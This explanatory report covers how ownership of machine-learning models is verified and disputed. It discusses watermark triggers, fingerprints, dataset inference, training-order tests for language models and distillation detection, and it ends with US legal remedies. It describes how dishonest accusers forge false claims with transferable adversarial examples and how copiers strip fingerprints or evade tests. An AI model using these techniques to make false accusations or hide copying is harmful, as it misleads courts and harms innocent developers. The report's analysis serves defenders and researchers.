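The simplest way to make a false claim is to choose the triggers after seeing the suspect model's answers. A dated commitment to the triggers prevents this, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that a dishonest accuser can succeed even with a commitment made before the suspect model existed.

The accuser trains a classifier for the same task, makes adversarial examples that fool it, and registers them as triggers. Such examples often fool other models for the task too, and the accuser makes this more likely by training several more classifiers and looking for alterations that fool all of them. A competitor's later model will then make many of the mistakes that the accuser registered at an earlier date.

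Liu and colleagues tried this with 100 triggers against innocent classifiers, including Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service whose architecture and training data they did not know. They compared the results with two thresholds that a judge might use. The strict threshold is the lowest match rate among known copies, and the middle one is halfway between that rate and the highest rate among independent models. In the table, the CIFAR-10 suspect differed from the accuser's model in both architecture and training images.

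| Mark the accuser claims to have used | Match rate, innocent CIFAR-10 model | Middle / strict threshold | Match rate, Amazon Rekognition | Middle / strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers with random labels | 94.3% | 29.0% / 48.0% | 68.4% | 42.4% / 59.0% |
| Entangled watermark | 69.3% | 32.9% / 64.0% | 68.0% | 2.9% / 2.0% |
| DAWN | 69.3% | 38.5% / 76.0% | 68.0% | 26.0% / 45.0% |

Every false claim in the table passed the middle threshold. According to the paper, only one tested scheme, which the table leaves out, withstood false claims at the strict threshold, but DAWN also did in the CIFAR-10 case shown here. The strict thresholds are also unrealistically high for copies made through queries, because the team's known copies started from the owner's weights. A copy made through queries usually keeps far fewer triggers, so a judge would have to lower the threshold to catch it,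 which would make false claims easier.

The attack takes little computing time. On CIFAR-10, making the triggers took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and each of the ten extra classifiers took 18 minutes. An accuser whose classifier was 75.0 percent accurate could still pass the middle thresholds against a suspect with 86.3 percent accuracy. But the accuser needs data similar to the suspect's training data, so models trained on rare or private data may be safer.

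### Random labels, dates and comparison models

These false claims work because the accuser can fit the pictures to the labels. If the accuser had to choose the pictures first and a judge then drew the labels at random, the binomial test would be valid whatever the pictures showed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge could choose all the triggers before the owner trains the model. Owners would then have to involve a judge for every model, although few models are ever disputed. DAWN couldn't use this remedy, because its triggers are customers' queries.

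In the scheme Poursiami and colleagues tested, a secret key generates both the trigger inputs and their labels. This leaves less room for manipulation, but the owner still chooses the key. With 50 triggers and ten classes, about one key in 3,400 gives at least 14 matches on any given model. A dishonest accuser could try thousands of keys on their own models and register the best one, hoping that other models label its triggers similarly. A judge can guard against this by requiring a p-value far below one divided by the number of keys anyone could try. DAWN's standard, one chance in $2^{64}$, would be strict enough.

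The judge can also train several independent models and test the triggers on them. If these models match too, the triggers don't show that the suspect is a copy. This check needs a dated commitment, because otherwise the accuser could query the suspect and prepare inputs that fool only that model, and the comparison models would then seem to confirm the accusation. Liu and colleagues also warn that an accuser could use repeated disputes to probe the judge's models, so the judge should limit disputes or charge for them.

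Developers could try to protect themselves by training on adversarial examples, which makes a model harder to fool. In one test, this cut false matches from 94.3 to 32.5 percent but also lowered accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 percent. The remaining match rate would still exceed the 29.0 percent middle threshold for triggers with random labels.

Dates also matter when both sides have a valid watermark. Poursiami and colleagues had a thief train a second watermark into a stolen model. In the conventional MNIST networks, the thief's mark matched on an average of 18.7 of 50 triggers, enough to pass the stricter test alongside the owner's mark in all three runs. The owner's mark had more matches there, but in one of the lightweight classifiers it matched on only 35.7 triggers, while the thief's matched on 48.0. Both passed again, and since the number of matches doesn't reliably identify the owner,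 only the dates of the commitments could settle the dispute.

The commitment should cover the model as well as the triggers, as it does in Liu and colleagues' procedure. Otherwise a thief could register some triggers, steal a model later and train the triggers into it. As of 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a dated commitment.

An owner whose model was copied through queries has a weaker case, because the copy usually lacks the owner's watermark. If the copier adds a watermark, it may be the only one there.

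### Fingerprints that add nothing to the model

An owner can also look for traits that the original model already has and that copies inherit. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, searched for altered pictures that a classifier and its copies misclassify in the same way but independent models do not. They trained 18 copies on the victim's labels and 18 independent models on the correct labels. A picture $x$ with wrong answer $t$ then gets the score

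$$C(x)=P_{\text{copies}}(t\mid x)\,\big(1-P_{\text{independent}}(t\mid x)\big)$$

where each $P$ is the share of those models that answer $t$. An algorithm alters pictures to raise the score and keeps those that reach at least 0.95. The scores were lower on models that the algorithm had not used. With the smallest alterations, new copies gave the expected wrong answer 85 percent of the time and new independent models 42 percent, so the score was $0.85\times0.58$, or 0.49. Larger alterations raised the rates to 98 and 75 percent and lowered the score to about 0.24.

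This fingerprint can pass to a copy because it concerns the task itself. The altered pictures are close to real ones and lie where the victim's class boundaries differ from those of other models. Ordinary queries help shape these boundaries in the copy. Copies repeat only a minority of their victim's mistakes overall, but the method selects ones that they do repeat.

The test perfectly separated copies from independent models on ten models that the method had not seen before. Ten models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and the rate can't be calculated from the number of classes, because independent models gave the expected wrong answer more than half the time. This is partly because almost any classifier that misreads a cat will call it a dog. A dishonest accuser could also skip the comparison with independent models. When Liu and colleagues did this, an independent CIFAR-10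 model matched 94.3 percent of the fingerprint, above even the strict threshold of 87.0 percent. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three other fingerprinting methods and proposes giving each fingerprint a prescribed target to prevent such claims.

An attacker can remove the fingerprint by training the copy on adversarial examples. In one test, this cut the match rate to 15 percent, and the copy was about as accurate as the victim model.

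### Recognising the training data

In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) look for traces of the owner's private training data in the suspect model. They reason that any copy, however the attacker made it, must contain some knowledge from those data. A classifier tends to place its training examples farther from its class boundaries than new examples, and copies may inherit some of this difference.

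A linear classifier shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, some useful features, and a list $n$ of $D$ random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$ that have nothing to do with the label. After one pass through the training data, starting from zero and with a step size of 1, the weights on the random numbers are

$$w=\sum_i y_i n_i$$

For a training example $j$, these weights add the following to the margin, which measures how far the example is on the correct side of the boundary:

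$$y_j\,w\cdot n_j=\lVert n_j\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq j}y_iy_j\,n_i\cdot n_j$$

The sum on the right averages zero, while $\lVert n_j\rVert^2$ averages $D\sigma^2$. A new example has no $\lVert n_j\rVert^2$ term, so its margin is smaller by $D\sigma^2$ on average. This difference is hard to see in a single example but visible in the average of many.

To test a real classifier, the owner adds more and more noise to a picture in a random direction until the label changes, and repeats this for 30 directions. A small model turns the 30 distances needed to change the label into a score, and a statistical test compares the scores of private and public pictures. With ten private pictures, Maini and colleagues got p-values of about $10^{-4}$ for CIFAR-10 copies made through queries, whether the attacker had used the original model's output scores or its labels. On CIFAR-100, the p-values were about 0.1,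 which is much weaker evidence. In most of their tests, the owner needed to reveal fewer than 50 private pictures to keep the intended false-alarm rate at 1 percent.

That false-alarm rate assumes that innocent models treat private and public pictures alike. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that they may not. In the original experiment, the innocent model had been trained on the same public pictures that the owner used to calibrate the test. Szyller and colleagues instead split the CIFAR-10 training pictures in half, giving one half to the owner and the other to an innocent developer. With ten private pictures, the test flagged the innocent model as stolen with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$, and using more pictures strengthened the false accusation. The p-value correctly ruled out chance, but the result came from the similarity between the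 two training sets rather than from copying.

This could easily happen, for example when two companies buy data from the same vendor. The test can also miss real theft. When a thief took the owner's data and trained on adversarial examples made from it, the average p-value rose to 0.15 and accuracy fell from 92 to 86 percent. The owner also has to show private examples to the suspect's service, which may be unacceptable for medical records.

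### Tests for language models

Similar behaviour is weak evidence for language models too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. The paper's test instead uses the order of the owner's training texts. A language model retains later texts somewhat better than earlier ones, so the owner checks whether the suspect assigns higher probabilities to texts that came later in the owner's training. If the owner shuffled the texts at random, an independent model can match their order only by chance, just as it can match random trigger labels only by chance, however similar its own training data.

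A test for traces of the order in which a model's training texts were presented gave a p-value of at most about $10^{-8}$ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. These versions had inherited the original models' weights. A copy trained only on the original's answers may not show such traces, because the order of the original training texts probably has little effect on ordinary answers.

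Some newer methods aim to detect copies trained on a model's answers, but the result can depend on which questions the attacker asked. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a fingerprint tied to school mathematics on student models trained with 1,000 questions each. The fingerprint appeared in 0 of 100 test answers when none of the training questions were about mathematics, in 57 when 50 were, and in 93 when 800 were. The threshold for a match was 22. No student model showed the fingerprint when tested on general questions. A negative result may therefore mean only that the attacker copied a different skill.

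The innocent models used for comparison also have to resemble a real suspect. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a text watermark on student models trained on a marked model's answers, using students of the unmarked model as controls. The test flagged the controls slightly more often than its 1 percent target, so the paper recommends including students of an unmarked model when setting the threshold.

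*Watermark Basins* (2026) tests for distillation using only the access an ordinary customer has. It lists three things that weaken its evidence: rewriting the teacher's reasoning traces before training, further fine-tuning, and asking questions outside the subject of the distillation.

### Access to the suspect and a neutral judge

An owner also needs suitable access to the suspect model. Dataset inference needs only the suspect's labels but takes up to 30,000 queries for 100 examples. The training-order test works best with exact token probabilities, which chat services often withhold, although the owner can estimate them from repeated answers. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect, plus logits from the owner's model, but it assumes that the suspect's provider does not detect, block or alter the test queries. A company that expects an accusation has a reason to interfere with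 them, and anomaly filters already catch many classifier triggers.

A neutral judge could run the queries unannounced and compare the results with a threshold fixed before any claim came in. In a court case, both sides might also have to open their models for inspection. For small classifiers, a judge could train a set of comparison models in an afternoon. Training even one independent model comparable to a leading chatbot would be far too expensive, so the judge would have to rely on other companies' models, some of which may have been trained on the same public text or on published chatbot answers. Training small control students, as in *WoE Wrote It?*, is cheaper, but it does not show how an independently trained frontier model would behave.

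### When is the copying unlawful?

Whether copying was authorised depends on how the developer got the answers and what the provider allowed, starting with its terms of service. A watermark cannot show either of these. Just Security describes the campaigns disclosed in February 2026 as deliberate evasion of agreed terms and geographic restrictions. But a contract normally binds only the people who accept it, so it may not bind a lab that bought transcripts from a vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Breaking a contract is also not in itself a crime. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress to criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service.

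Copyright offers little help with text that a model writes by itself, because US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025. American AI companies are also defending copyright lawsuits over their own training data.

Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps confidential. A provider keeps a model's weights confidential but sends the model's answers to customers. Just Security calls it a novel question whether answers extracted on a large scale can be trade secrets. This makes charges under the Economic Espionage Act and sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 uncertain.

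The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, may be a better fit because the attackers used fraudulent accounts. Account records would be the main evidence, since the offence depends on how someone got access, not on what a later model learned. Prosecutors would still find it hard to enforce an indictment against people in China.

The US government could also act without a criminal trial. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign company by adding it to the Entity List, which requires only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". According to Just Security, the February disclosures appear to meet this standard for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It proposes starting with the Entity List, then creating a dedicated sanctions programme by executive order, and blocking the companies' assets only if they continue.

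The White House memo and the House committee's bill of April 2026 also concern foreign distillers. They would do little to help an American company that accused another American company of copying its model. That dispute would still depend mainly on contracts, trade secrets and computer access, and on whether the accuser could convince a court that the models were similar because of copying.
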